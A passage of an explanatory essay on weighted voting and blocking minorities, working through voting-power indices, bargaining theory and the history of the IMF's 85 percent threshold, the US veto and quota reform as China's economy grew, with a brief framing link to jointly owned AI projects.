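# Weighted voting and blocking minorities in the IMF, the World Bank and Intelsat, and what they teach the designers of shared AI projects

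## How vote weights and thresholds create a veto

Under weighted voting, the members of an organisation cast different numbers of votes, usually because they pay in different sums or use a shared service to different extents. Companies use it at shareholders' meetings. The United Nations General Assembly and the World Trade Organisation give each country one vote, while the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the regional development banks weight their members' votes, as Leech (2002) points out in *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund*. Bodies with weighted votes often require a large majority for their most important decisions, and this combination can give a member a veto even where no article of the founding treaty grants one. Such arrangements come under strain when members' economic weight changes but their votes do not.

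The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that have trouble paying their foreign bills. Each of its 191 members contributes a sum called a quota, which determines most of its votes. The United States has the most votes, 16.49 percent of the total according to *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025). The World Bank lends for development, and a member's votes there depend mainly on the capital it holds. Intelsat, founded in 1964, ran a shared system of communications satellites, and its members voted in proportion to their investment shares in the system. Some proposals for AI projects owned jointly by several countries also rely on weighted votes. Members' contributions to such a project could shift faster than they did in any of these bodies.

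### The blocking share

A member's voting share is its votes as a percentage of all votes in the body. The threshold is the percentage of votes that a decision needs to pass. A threshold well above half, such as 70 or 85 percent, is a supermajority. A blocking share is a voting share so large that the other members cannot reach the threshold on their own.

A member can block a decision alone if its share of the total votes is greater than 100 percent minus the threshold, because the other members then hold too few votes to reach the threshold without it. At a threshold of 85 percent, any member with more than 15 percent can do this. A member with exactly 15 percent cannot, because the others still hold the 85 percent they need.

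Groups can do the same sum. Members whose shares add up to more than 100 − q form a blocking minority, even if each of them is far too small to block alone. The Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote on laws, has a rule of this kind. For votes in which only some member states take part, the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* page gives a threshold of 65 percent of the participating states' population and a blocking minority of more than 35 percent. (The Council also counts heads: 55 percent of the states must agree, and the blocking group needs one state more than the population figure alone would require.)

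A member whose share of the vote is shrinking towards the blocking share can keep its veto by resisting any further loss of votes or by persuading the others to raise the threshold.

### Four members, three thresholds

Suppose a body has four members: A with 40 percent of the votes, B with 30, C with 20 and D with 10. Each can vote yes or no, so there are 16 possible coalitions of yes-voters, including the empty one. At a threshold of 51 percent, seven of them win: A and B (70), A and C (60), A, B and C (90), A, B and D (80), A, C and D (70), B, C and D (60), and all four (100). No member has a veto, because a veto would take more than 49 percent of the votes.

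The Banzhaf index measures a member's voting power by counting the winning coalitions that would lose without that member. There are seven winning coalitions here. The coalition of A and B needs both members. A, B and C together could still win without B or without C, but not without A. The full coalition could lose any one member and still win. Across the seven, A's vote is decisive in five cases, B's in three, C's in three and D's in one, for a total of 12. Each member's index is its portion of that total: 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12. The index is named after John Banzhaf, who published it in an American law review in 1965, although Lionel Penrose had worked out the underlying measure two decades earlier. *Voting Power of Teams Working Together* (Zwillinger, 2013) analyses the same game with votes of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a threshold of 6, and gets the same fractions. It also counts the cases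 in which a member could turn a losing coalition into a winning one by joining it, which doubles every count but leaves the proportions unchanged.

B's ten extra points give it 50% more votes than C but no more power, because any partners who could win with B could also win with C.

If the threshold rises to 85 percent, only two coalitions win: A, B and C with 90 percent, and all four with 100. Both need A, B and C, and neither needs D, so the index is 1/3 each for A, B and C, and zero for D. A, B and C each hold more than 15 percent, so by the subtraction rule each has a veto. D has no influence, despite holding 10 percent of the votes. Luxembourg was in D's position from 1958 to 1972. It had a vote in the council of ministers of what is now the European Union, but that vote could never change the outcome, however the other countries voted.

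| Threshold | Winning coalitions, of 16 | A (40%) | B (30%) | C (20%) | D (10%) | Who can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 7 | 5/12 | 3/12 | 3/12 | 1/12 | Nobody |
| 70 | 5 | 5/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | A |
| 85 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | A, B and C |

The middle row shows that A's advantage does not shrink steadily as the threshold rises. At 70 percent, A is the only member with a veto, and its index is higher than at 51 percent. B, with exactly 30 percent of the votes, just misses having a veto. A's advantage disappears only when the threshold is high enough to give B and C a veto too.

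### Equal power, and less of it

The same levelling appears in the IMF, a real body with many members. Petróczy calculated every member's Banzhaf index at each threshold from 50 to 87 percent. At 50 percent, the largest member has 23.26 percent of the total power and Japan, the next largest, has 5.54 percent. At 85 percent, both have 2.90 percent, and Italy, with about half of Japan's votes, has 2.81 percent. The smallest members remain far behind, with Afghanistan's index rising from 0.09 percent to 0.15 percent. Petróczy finds that power matches voting share most closely at a threshold of 58 or 59 percent, far below the supermajorities that international bodies tend to choose.

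A high threshold also makes the body less able to act. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, treated this ability as a quantity in its own right. It is usually measured as the share of possible coalitions that win. In the four-member body, that share falls from 7/16 at a threshold of 51 to 2/16 at 85. The fall is much steeper with more members. Using the IMF's votes for 1999, Leech finds that half of all coalitions win under a simple majority, about 3 percent at a threshold of 70, and roughly one in 80,000 at 85. Coleman applied the idea to the United Nations Security Council and concluded that its rules had nearly immobilized it from the start and that enlarging it made the problem worse.

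Coleman's approach also separates a member's power to prevent action from its power to initiate it. At a 51 percent threshold, A can defeat five of the seven winning coalitions by leaving, and can make five of the nine losing ones win by joining. At 85 percent, it can defeat both of the winning coalitions, but can make only two of the 14 losing ones win. A has gained a veto but lost most of its ability to get its own proposals through, because B and C have gained vetoes too.

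The calculation treats every coalition as equally likely, as if each government tossed a coin. In practice, governments have allies, negotiate, and seldom bring forward a proposal that they expect to lose, so "one in 80,000" is not a forecast of how often the IMF will fail to decide. Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis, two political scientists, objected in the 1990s that nobody can learn anything about decisions in the European Union from an index that ignores preferences. Leech replies that the indices are meant for designing institutions, not for modelling behaviour. He concedes that the IMF prefers consensus and rarely holds a formal vote, but argues that members bargain with the voting strengths in mind. His defence seems right as far as it goes, because the indices are good for comparing voting rules even though they predict outcomes poorly.

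Another measure, the Shapley–Shubik index, is the probability that a member's arrival makes a coalition win when members join one at a time in random order. In the four-member example it gives the same fractions as Banzhaf's at both 51 and 85 percent, but in other cases the two differ widely. Petróczy considers a member with 20 percent of the votes and a threshold of 50 percent. As the remaining votes are divided among more and more tiny members, the big member's Shapley–Shubik index tends to 25 percent and its Banzhaf index to 100 percent. Leech and Petróczy both prefer Banzhaf's, largely because Leech's earlier work on company shareholders found that it better fitted independent evidence about who held influence. The subtraction rule for vetoes needs neither index, and it explains most of what happened at the IMF, the World Bank and Intelsat.

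### Bargaining while power shifts

So far the example has assumed that voting shares are fixed. Now suppose everyone can see that D's economy is growing fast, and D wants to pay in more and have more votes. Reweighting, which means changing members' voting shares to match new contributions, use or economic size, seems to benefit both D and the body. Political scientists studying war have explained why such a bargain is difficult.

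Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why two sides sometimes fail to reach a settlement, given that fighting is costly and there should always be some settlement both would prefer to war. One of his answers is the commitment problem, which is the difficulty of making a bargain that a party will still have reason to keep once its power has grown.

In Fearon's model, a rising state and a declining one bargain over the same stake in each period. The rising state's chance of winning a war is p₁ today and a higher p₂ from tomorrow on. Once strong, it will demand whatever its new strength allows, and no higher authority can hold it to an earlier promise. The most it can do to keep the peace is give up the entire stake today, and even that may be too little. The declining state does better by attacking at once if δp₂ − p₁ is greater than c(1 − δ)², where c is its cost of fighting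 and δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the next period counts relative to this one. In Fearon's words, the declining state fights because "it fears the peace it will have to accept". It need not expect an attack, and neither side has misjudged the other.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found one condition behind several versions of this story. Let V be the whole value at stake over time, M₁ and M₂ what the rising and the declining side could each secure today without an agreement, and M₁′ what the rising side could secure tomorrow. Bargaining breaks down if

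δM₁′ − M₁ > V − (M₁ + M₂).

The left-hand term is the growth in the rising side's power from one period to the next. The right-hand term is the surplus from agreeing, meaning what would be left over after each side had received as much as it could get alone. A large, sudden shift in power exceeds the surplus, but a gradual one may leave room for a deal. In Powell's simplest case, if a war would destroy a fifth of the stake and both sides are patient, the chance of victory has to shift by more than 25 percentage points before the declining side prefers to fight.

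In a body like the World Bank, the counterpart of war is the outside option, which is what a member can do if it leaves the body or works around it, for example by founding a rival. The analogy is loose, because treaties and shared staff make promises inside an organisation somewhat firmer than promises between enemies, and because there are usually more than two members. But the core problem is the same. Members use their votes to decide how to change the votes, so a concession now weakens the declining member in the next negotiation, and the rising member cannot easily promise that it will not ask for more.

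*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) contains a further result that bears on vetoes in particular. It concerns disputes in which the prize is itself a source of strength, such as land with military value. As Powell restates it, if every small concession shifts power only slightly, the two sides never fight, and the weaker one concedes a little at a time. If power jumps at some point, as it might when a mountain pass changes hands, bargaining can break down there. Powell adds that when fighting destroys a fixed fraction of the stake, only a fairly large jump guarantees a breakdown.

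A veto is all or nothing, so a small change in voting share can remove it. Suppose that, with the earlier threshold of 85, C transfers votes to D one percentage point at a time. As C falls from 20 percent to 16, it keeps its veto and its index of 1/3, and D still has no power. The fifth point takes C to 15 percent, where it loses its veto and its index drops to 1/8. D's index rises from zero to 1/8, and those of A and B rise to 3/8 each, although neither has gained any votes. A declining member would probably give up votes fairly readily while it is well above the blocking share, but strongly resist losing more once it is close to losing its veto.

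### Reassurance and deadlock

A veto can replace the promise that the rising member cannot make. If any later reweighting needs 85 percent of the votes, C can give up four points now without having to rely on D's restraint later, because the next change will also need C's agreement. In Powell's terms, the veto limits how much more the rising side can secure in the next period, which leaves more room for a bargain in this one. Fearon mentions a different remedy, in which the rising state gives away or limits some of its new strength so that others have less to fear from it. A cap on any one member's votes, whatever it pays in, would work similarly.

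Members that were weak from the beginning may want the same protection. *The impact of enlargement on the balance of power in the Council*, from SIEPS, a Swedish institute for research on European policy, discusses how the EU might give up unanimous decisions as it takes in new countries. It argues that the large states would have to offer the smaller ones something in return, and lists supermajority requirements as one possibility. But a high threshold protects small members only if enough of them can vote together to exceed the blocking share. In the four-member example, D gets nothing from it, because it has only 10 percent and no ally willing to vote no.

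C's veto is a problem because it covers the decision that would bring votes back into line with power. Once C is down to 16 percent, it can block any reweighting that would take away another point, and A and B cannot outvote it however much they want D's money. D might come to supply 30 percent of the funds with 14 percent of the votes. It can then withhold its contribution or put its effort into the outside option. C's veto can't prevent either, so it protects C only as long as D thinks the body is worth staying in.

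All of this assumes that shares change by a vote. If the founding agreement instead sets them by a formula, such as each member's use of the service in the previous year, C can use its veto only if someone proposes to change the formula.

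## The IMF's 85 percent rule and the American veto

The IMF uses a formula to turn each member's quota into votes, but quotas change only when members with 85 percent of the votes agree. The United States has 16.49 percent, so no quota change can pass without its agreement.

### From quotas to votes

Each IMF member has basic votes and quota votes. Under the current text of the IMF's founding treaty, the *Articles of Agreement* (2020), basic votes make up 5.502 percent of the total, and members share them equally. Each member has one quota vote for every SDR 100,000 of its quota.

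The IMF keeps its accounts in special drawing rights (SDRs), a reserve asset that its members agreed to create in the late 1960s. A government can exchange its SDRs for a usable currency with another member that the IMF chooses. Joseph Gold, the IMF's general counsel, explained in *Legal Technique in the Creation of a New International Reserve Asset* (1969) that no gold or currency backs the SDR, only the members' legal obligation to accept it. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025) puts the American quota at about $112 billion. At that rate, an SDR is worth roughly $1.35, and each quota-based vote stands for about $135,000.

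The American quota is SDR 82,994.2 million, according to the IMF's page on the United States. At one vote per SDR 100,000, that gives the United States 829,942 votes. About 1,452 basic votes bring its total to 831,394, or 16.49 percent of the roughly 5.04 million votes in the IMF. Ethiopia's quota of SDR 300.7 million gives it 3,007 votes, and the same number of basic votes brings its total to 4,459, or 0.09 percent. The American quota is 276 times Ethiopia's, but the United States has only 186 times as many votes, because basic votes make up a third of Ethiopia's total and almost none of the American total.

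Each IMF member originally had 250 basic votes, and that number stayed fixed while quotas grew. According to *The Governance* (2024), basic votes fell from 12.4 percent of the total, counting the countries at the 1944 Bretton Woods conference, to 2.1 percent. An amendment that took effect in 2011 set them at 5.502 percent of the total, so quota increases no longer erode their share. Returning to 12.4 percent would help Ethiopia a good deal, but the United States would still have about 15.3 percent of the votes, enough for a veto.

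Members' votes also depend on their lending and borrowing through the IMF on two matters: waiving the conditions for borrowing and declaring a member ineligible to borrow. A country gains one vote for every SDR 400,000 of its currency that the IMF has sold to others on balance, and a borrower loses one vote for every SDR 400,000 it has drawn. The amount counted cannot exceed the member's quota, so Ethiopia could lose at most 751 votes. The adjustment does not apply to votes on quotas or amendments.

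### Which decisions need which majority

The Articles set a simple majority as the default and specify each exception. The list of main exceptions below draws partly on a table by the IMF's Legal Department in *IMF Financial Operations 2016*.

| Majority | Decisions | Can the United States block alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 85 percent of all votes | Changing quotas; amending the Articles (which also takes three-fifths of the members); creating SDRs; selling gold; expelling a member (which also takes a majority of the governors); changing the standard periods for repaying loans | Yes |
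| 70 percent of all votes | Setting the interest rates on loans and SDRs; choosing how members pay for quota increases; postponing a member's repayment; suspending a member's voting rights | No |
| More than half of the votes cast | Everything else, including most loans to individual countries | No |

Gold (1976), in *A Report on Certain Recent Legal Developments in the International Monetary Fund*, described decisions that require a 70 percent majority as operational but not quite routine, and those that require 85 percent as mattering more to the monetary system. He admitted that no single principle explains every item on the longer list.

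The two supermajorities are shares of all members' votes, while the simple majority is a share of only the votes cast. A member that abstains on a loan is therefore left out of the count, but abstaining on a quota change has the same effect as voting no. This means the United States can block a change in quotas by not voting.

The United States cannot block an ordinary loan alone. If every member voted, it would need partners with about another 33.5 percent of the votes to deny the loan a majority. It also needs partners to block decisions that require 70 percent, and Japan and China together would not be enough. The IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2017) lists the three countries with a combined 28.78 percent of the votes, and they would need more than 30 percent.

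The IMF also cannot change any member's quota without that member's consent. This rule protects Ethiopia as much as the United States, and it is one of three provisions that members can amend only unanimously. But it protects the size of a member's quota, not its share of the votes. If the other members raised their quotas by about SDR 48 billion in all, a tenth of the present total, and the American quota stayed the same, the United States would fall to 15 percent of the votes and lose its veto. To prevent that, it needs the power to block increases in other countries' quotas.

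Congress holds part of the American veto. The bill text in the U.S. Senate's *Amendments of the Bretton Woods Agreements Act* (1976) barred the president and all other officials from consenting to a new American quota or accepting an amendment to the Articles unless Congress had authorized it by law. The Congressional Research Service's *International Monetary Fund (IMF) Reform* concludes that, by extension, Congress has a veto over amendments. A government can therefore support a reform in negotiations and vote for it, but be unable to consent because its legislature has not authorized it.

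### Did the threshold rise to save the veto?

American negotiators wanted a veto from the start. Leech recounts that they proposed requiring a four-fifths majority for the most important decisions when the United States was due to have about 33 percent of the votes. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, preferred simple majorities. He warned the House of Lords in 1943 that small groups could use the rule against the United States. The gold-producing countries, for example, might stop it from changing the gold value of the dollar. In a letter that summer, he added that the rule would limit America's power to get changes as much as it would increase its power to block them.

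The Americans prevailed, and the original Articles, printed in the U.S. Statutes at Large, required a four-fifths majority for any change in quotas. Amendments needed the approval of three-fifths of the members, holding four-fifths of the votes.

Gold puts the American share of the vote in 1969 at about 22 percent, which was already enough to block decisions at a threshold of 80 percent, where anything above 20 would do. That does not fit the usual account, in which the threshold rose to 85 percent because the American share was falling. Leech gives a version of this account in a footnote, saying that members raised the threshold in 1969 so that the United States could contribute less and keep its veto.

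The six members of the Common Market, the forerunner of the European Union, gained a veto in 1969. Together they had about 16 percent of the votes, enough to block a decision that needed an 85 percent majority but not one that needed 80 percent. IMF members were then negotiating the First Amendment, which created the SDR, and the Europeans wanted a say over how many SDRs it would issue. Gold writes that giving the Common Market an influence comparable to America's required a special majority that the original Articles did not contain.

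American papers from the negotiations support him. Frederick Deming's 1967 *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of the Treasury for Monetary Affairs* treats a European veto as a danger. The Common Market's finance ministers had just endorsed an 85 percent majority for creating reserves and for general changes in quotas. Deming feared that the Common Market's six members would vote as a bloc, that France would dictate the bloc's position, and that the new reserve asset would never come into use. He had told the other delegations that he wanted a very high majority, together with some device to stop one country or a small group from vetoing a decision. (The United States could already veto a decision on its own at 80 percent.) The following year, *Time* reported from the ministers' meeting that the United States had withdrawn its objections and that the delegates had accepted French demands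 for a Common Market veto.

The First Amendment took effect in July 1969 and raised the threshold only for some decisions. Its text, reproduced in New Zealand Legislation's *International Finance Agreements Amendment Act 1968* (1968), required 85 percent for quota changes resulting from a general review, the IMF's regular examination of all quotas. Amendments to the Articles and all other quota changes still required four-fifths.

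In the mid-1970s, IMF members were negotiating both a Second Amendment and a new set of quotas. They had agreed to double the oil exporters' share of quotas, which raised that group's votes from 5.49 to 9.90 percent of the total, so the industrial countries' share had to fall. The American share of the vote was to drop from 20.75 to 19.96 percent, 0.04 of a percentage point short of what the United States needed to block an 80 percent majority. Gold reports that the United States accepted the cut on the understanding that every remaining 80 percent majority, including the one for amendments, would rise to 85.

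| Date | Threshold for quota changes | Threshold for amendments | US share of votes | Would the US have had a veto at 80 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 | 80 | 80 | about 33 | Yes |
| 1969, First Amendment | 85 after a general review, otherwise 80 | 80 | about 22 | Yes |
| 1978, Second Amendment | 85 | 85 | 19.96, as agreed in 1976 | No, by 0.04 points |
| 1999 | 85 | 85 | 17.55 | No |
| 2025 | 85 | 85 | 16.49 | No |

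The United States could instead have held out for another twentieth of a percentage point of the vote, but the next quota review would have put its veto at risk again. The higher threshold gave it almost five points of room, of which it has since used about three and a half. With 20.75 percent of the vote, it could still block the amendment that everyone else wanted, and it used that power to secure the higher threshold.

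The Second Amendment also let the United States block more decisions, even as its share of the votes fell. The amendment reduced the number of different special majorities to two, 70 and 85 percent, with one exception, but Gold notes that it greatly increased the number of decisions that required a special majority.

### Who else could block

Gold pointed out in 1976 that any group with more than 15 percent of the votes, whether organised or formed for the occasion, would be in the same position as the United States. Several groups have enough votes. The 27 members of the European Union together have about 25.5 percent. Japan and China together have a little over 12 percent, so they would need a third partner with about 3 percent, and Germany has more than 5. The five original BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) fall just short, with about 14.1 percent, but Egypt,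 Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates have since joined and bring the total to about 16.8. Ethiopia has only 0.09 percent but belongs to a group that could block a decision, though the group could do so without Ethiopia's votes.

The United States can block a decision that needs 85 percent of the votes on its own, whereas the EU's members have to vote together to do so. They could all vote no on quotas, because the Board of Governors decides those and its members vote separately. Each country has one governor, usually its finance minister or central bank chief. Voting together is harder on the Executive Board, which handles day-to-day business. Most of its 25 directors represent several countries and must cast all their votes as a single block. In 2017 one director voted for Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus and Luxembourg, but also for Armenia, Georgia, Israel and others,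 and no agreement among the Europeans could have split that director's votes.

In 1967, Deming expected Germany and Italy to want new reserves sooner than France did, and he feared that if the six countries made a habit of voting together, the most reluctant one would control all their votes. A bloc that decides by unanimity does give each member a veto over anything that needs the bloc's support, however few votes that member has.

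### A veto that nobody casts

Formal votes are rare at the IMF because, as Leech explains, a contested vote would expose members' disagreements. Members instead talk until they reach a consensus, especially on the Executive Board. Leech compares them to a company's big shareholders, who rarely force a ballot at the annual meeting but whose views the managers know and respect.

Under these conditions, a veto can affect decisions without being used. If the IMF's staff and the other members expect the United States to refuse a plan for quotas, they have little reason to bring it to a vote. They will change the plan, offer something in exchange, or drop it. In the bargain of 1976, for example, the United States agreed to the new quotas and the amendment in return for a higher threshold.

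This makes the veto's influence hard to measure. If the United States goes a long time without voting no, that could mean it likes what other members propose, or that they propose only what it will accept. Officials in the 1967 and 1976 negotiations recorded what they wanted and what they gave up, which is enough evidence to tell the two apart, but most consensus decisions leave much less.

### What the rule does to American power

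Leech tested Keynes's warning, which was a guess about bargaining, by calculation, using the votes held by the IMF's 178 members in 1999. Those members could form 2¹⁷⁸ possible coalitions, too many to list, so he used an algorithm that treats a few large members separately from the many small ones.

With 17.55 percent of the votes, the United States had 25.40 percent of the power under a simple majority, as measured by the Banzhaf index. Japan had 6.30 percent of the votes and 5.55 percent of the power. Under the 85 percent rule, the American share of power fell to 3.573 percent and Japan's to 3.565 percent. The two shares are also almost equal in Petróczy's later figures. On the Executive Board, which then had 24 voters instead of 178, the American share fell from 22.27 percent under a simple majority to 6.45 percent under the 85 percent rule.

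Leech then used Coleman's distinction between the power to prevent action and the power to initiate it. For each country, the table gives the percentage of winning coalitions that would lose if it left (the power to prevent action) and the percentage of losing coalitions that would win if it joined (the power to initiate action).

| Threshold | US: prevent | US: initiate | Japan: prevent | Japan: initiate |
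|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 76.4% | 76.4% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 70 | 99.99% | 3.3% | 79.4% | 2.6% |
| 85 | 100% | 0.001% | 99.8% | 0.001% |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 85 percent adds less than 24 percentage points to America's power to prevent action but takes away nearly all its power to initiate it, which illustrates Keynes's point.

The figure for Japan is a reason for caution. It suggests that Japan can stop 99.8 percent of the coalitions that would otherwise win, yet nobody at the IMF thinks Japan has a veto over quotas. The figure is so high because the calculation treats every coalition as equally likely. When each country votes at random, 85 percent of the votes very rarely fall on one side. By Leech's figures, about 99.5 percent of the winning coalitions have less than 90 percent of the votes, so nearly all of them would fail if Japan left. A real quota plan comes to a vote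 after months of negotiation and may have the support of almost everyone. It would then still pass if Japan withdrew its support, but not if the United States did.

Leech also ran the calculation backwards, to find the votes that would give each country as much power as its actual share of the votes. He started with a guess, worked out the indices, and corrected each country's weight by a fraction of the error:

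new weight = old weight + λ × (target power − current power)

Here λ is a positive number that sets the size of the step. He repeated the step until the errors were almost zero. To have 17.55 percent of the power, the United States would need 14.06 percent of the votes under a simple majority and 69.78 percent under the 85 percent rule.

He advises the IMF to drop its supermajorities, and the United States to support the change if it wants more influence. This makes sense if a country cares as much about passing new decisions as about stopping them. But a government that mainly fears changes to the IMF's constitution may reasonably prefer a certain veto to a better chance of passing its own proposals. That seems to have been the American view in 1944 and again in 1976.

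The objection that such indices ignore preferences and alliances is especially strong at the IMF. The quotas agreed in 1976 cut the industrial countries' combined share of the votes from 57.74 to 55.09 percent, which was still a majority. Whenever they all agreed on a loan, no developing country's vote could change the outcome, whatever its index. Leech accepts that the rich countries dominate in practice, but replies that anyone who knows the alliances can treat each one as a single voter and recalculate the indices. *A New Analysis of A Priori Voting Power in the IMF* does something similar with the groups of countries that share a director, and finds that the arrangement gives disproportionate power to some small European countries, above all Belgium and the Netherlands. Leech's reply works where the groups are fixed, as these nearly are, but it works less well for quota negotiations,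 where countries that normally vote together compete for the same shares. Gold says the hardest bargaining in 1976 took place inside each group, especially among the industrial countries.

### For and against the veto

The main argument for the veto is that it keeps the largest contributor in the IMF. The Congressional Research Service counts about $112 billion in American quota commitments and $76 billion in a supplementary credit line, together 14.5 percent of the IMF's main lending resources. A country that lends on this scale will want to be sure that the borrowers, or the other lenders, cannot rewrite the terms. Congress has cared about voting weight. The 1976 bill required the American governor to vote against setting up a proposed council of ministers if the United States would have less weight there than in the IMF as a whole.

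The founders also used votes to persuade countries to join. The Bretton Woods Committee quotes discussions from 1944 in which the Americans were ready to give the Soviet Union and China larger quotas than their trade justified, because they needed both countries in the war. The Soviet Union never joined, so a generous quota was not enough. Japan, with the second-largest quota, has stayed for decades without a veto. The evidence shows that the United States has demanded a veto as a condition of its agreement, but it does not show that the United States would leave if it lost one.

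Gold offers another defence, which applies to the 85 percent rule more than to the American veto. Many IMF decisions depend on governments acting on them. Under the Second Amendment, for instance, the IMF could recommend a general system of exchange rates but could not make any country adopt it. A recommendation with 85 percent of the votes behind it had a fair chance of being followed.

Critics of the IMF argue in the Bretton Woods Project's *Bridging the democratic deficit* (2007) that it is losing its standing because developing countries have too little control over its decisions. Leech and Leech (2003), in *Voting Power in the Bretton Woods Institutions*, see a further problem of democratic legitimacy: even if a country accepts its share of the votes, it does not get a matching share of the power. Some reformers would give each country one vote, and others would require a majority of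 countries as well as a majority of the weighted votes. The second reform would help small members block decisions they dislike, but it would leave the American veto in place. Amendments already need the support of three-fifths of the members, and the United States can still block them. Removing the veto would require a lower threshold or a smaller American share of the votes.

Critics also blame the American veto for deadlock. According to an official IMF history, the political commitments behind a quota increase are hard to secure without an obvious crisis, so the IMF's resources have gone through long declines and sudden jumps. It is less clear how much of this is due to the veto. The 85 percent rule also lets the Europeans block increases, and even without the rule, an increase would need the consent of each country that has to pay. In 2023 the governors approved a new round of quota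 increases without an American veto. Two years later the increases had still not taken effect, because Congress had not passed the law that would let the United States accept its own.

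## IMF quota reform as China's economy grew

China produced 3.6 percent of the world's output in 2000 and 17.7 percent in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026). Its share of the IMF's votes has roughly doubled since 2001, to 6.08 percent. Only the United States and Japan have larger shares. Japan has 6.14 percent of the votes, though its economy is far smaller than China's.

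The table compares China's votes after each reform with its share of world output in the same year. Output is measured at market exchange rates, and the figures before 2024 are rounded.

| Year | What changed | China's share of world output | China's share of votes | US share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Special increase for China after Hong Kong's return | about 4 | 2.9 | about 17 |
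| 2006 | Special increases for China, South Korea, Mexico and Turkey | about 5 | 3.7 | 16.8 |
| 2011 | The 2008 reform took effect | about 10 | 3.8 | 16.7 |
| 2016 | The 2010 package took effect | about 15 | 6.1 | 16.5 |
| 2024 | Nothing since 2016 | 17.7 | 6.1 | 16.5 |

In 2001 China had about 0.7 percent of IMF votes for each percent of world output it produced. By 2011 it had less than 0.4 percent. China's 2016 quota increase was by far its largest, but it only brought the ratio back to just over 0.4, and the ratio has since fallen to about a third.

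China's share of the vote rose by more than three percentage points over these years, while the United States' share fell by little more than half a point. Most of China's gain came from other members, including Saudi Arabia and several European countries.

### The 2008 formula

The IMF's Articles require a general review of quotas at least every five years, but they contain no rule for dividing quotas among members. Negotiators have used formulas since 1944. According to *A Challenging Imperative*, a report for Boston University by Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques (2025), the founders chose the first formula's variables and weights to fit shares that the major economies had already agreed.

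The IMF's governors adopted the present formula in 2008, the first new one in more than 25 years. It gives each member a calculated quota share:

(0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

GDP is the country's output, averaged over three years. Openness is the sum of its receipts from abroad and payments abroad for trade, income and transfers, averaged over five years. Variability measures how far its receipts and capital flows swing around their trend over 13 years, which indicates how likely the country is to need a loan. Reserves are its official holdings of foreign currency, gold and SDRs. Each variable enters as a percentage of the world total, so a country with a tenth of the world's reserves scores 10 on that variable.

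The exponent, 0.95, is the compression factor. Raising numbers to a power below 1 narrows the gaps between them. If one country's weighted average is 100 times another's, its calculated share is only about 79 times as large (100^0.95). The IMF then rescales the results to add up to 100. Compression lowers the calculated shares of the eight largest members and raises everyone else's.

Openness draws the most criticism. It counts gross flows, so a car part that crosses three borders on its way into a finished car counts three times. This favours countries in tightly linked regions such as the euro area. Colodenco and colleagues find that openness accounts for 70 percent of Luxembourg's calculated share and GDP for only 5 percent. IMF studies in 2013 and 2014 found no evidence that variability predicts which countries will need to borrow. Variability also tracks openness so closely that it repeats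 much of the same information.

### Market prices or purchasing power

GDP makes up half the formula. Countries' GDPs can be compared by converting them into dollars at market exchange rates or by using purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for differences in prices. A haircut costs much less in India than in Switzerland, so at market rates a thousand Indian haircuts add much less to world output than a thousand Swiss ones, while PPP counts them about equally.

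Measuring output at market exchange rates suits an institution that lends hard currency, because these rates show what a country's money can buy abroad and so how much it could contribute. But they swing with the currency markets, and a poor country's economy can appear to shrink in a crisis even if it produces as much as before. Purchasing power parity (PPP) gives a better idea of how much people in a country produce, though statisticians have to estimate the prices. For 142 of the 190 members that Colodenco and colleagues examined, output was larger by PPP than at market rates. The formula blends the two measures, with 60 percent of the weight on market rates and 40 percent on PPP. Members agreed in 2008 to revisit the use of PPP after 20 years.

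China has less at stake than it once did in the dispute over how much weight the quota formula should give to output measured by purchasing power parity (PPP). In 2008 China's share of world output was considerably larger by PPP than at market rates, but in the data for 2020 to 2022 it was 19.1 percent by PPP and 18.3 percent at market rates. The output of the rest of emerging Asia is twice as large by PPP as at market rates, mostly because of India and Indonesia. Giving PPP more weight would now help India much more than China.

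The IMF's quota formula suited the United States when members adopted it. It gave the United States about 19 percent of quotas, more than it held at the time, and China about 6.4 percent. The United States gave up part of the increase it could have claimed. With data up to 2022, the same formula gives the United States 14.78 percent and China 14.61 percent.

These are only calculated shares, and members negotiate the actual quotas. They can divide an increase in proportion to existing quotas, which leaves every share unchanged. They can also divide it by the formula or give it to selected countries. Historically, members have distributed about 70 percent of all increases in proportion to existing quotas. Members also keep their existing quotas, so even the part divided by the formula moves a member only partway towards its calculated share.

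### The 2010 package

The 2008 reform raised China's votes very little and did not take effect until March 2011. By then members had agreed on a larger reform. The financial crisis had left the IMF short of money, and the governments of the G20, a group of large economies, had promised emerging economies a bigger share of quotas.

The governors approved the new package in December 2010. It doubled total quotas, from about SDR 238 billion to SDR 477 billion, and shifted more than 6 percent of quota shares to fast-growing emerging and developing economies. China's quota share rose from 4.0 to 6.4 percent, moving it from sixth place to third. Brazil, India and Russia joined the ten largest members. The American quota share fell only from 17.7 to 17.4 percent, so the United States kept its veto.

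The package also included an amendment to the Articles that required all Executive Board directors to be elected. Until then, the five largest members had each appointed a director, and the other members had elected the rest. The advanced European countries promised to give up two of their seats.

Because of this amendment, Congress could block the package. The quota increases needed the consent of members with 70 percent of quotas, which the other members could provide without the United States. But the increases could not take effect before the amendment did, and the amendment needed 85 percent of the votes. The other members had only about 83.3 percent.

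### Five years in Congress

The Obama administration had helped to negotiate the package, and in 2013 it asked Congress to approve it. The cost should not have been a great obstacle, because the total American commitment would not change. The American quota would rise by about SDR 41 billion, and the country's credit line in the New Arrangements to Borrow would fall by the same amount. These arrangements are standing promises by 40 governments and central banks to lend to the IMF if its quotas run short.

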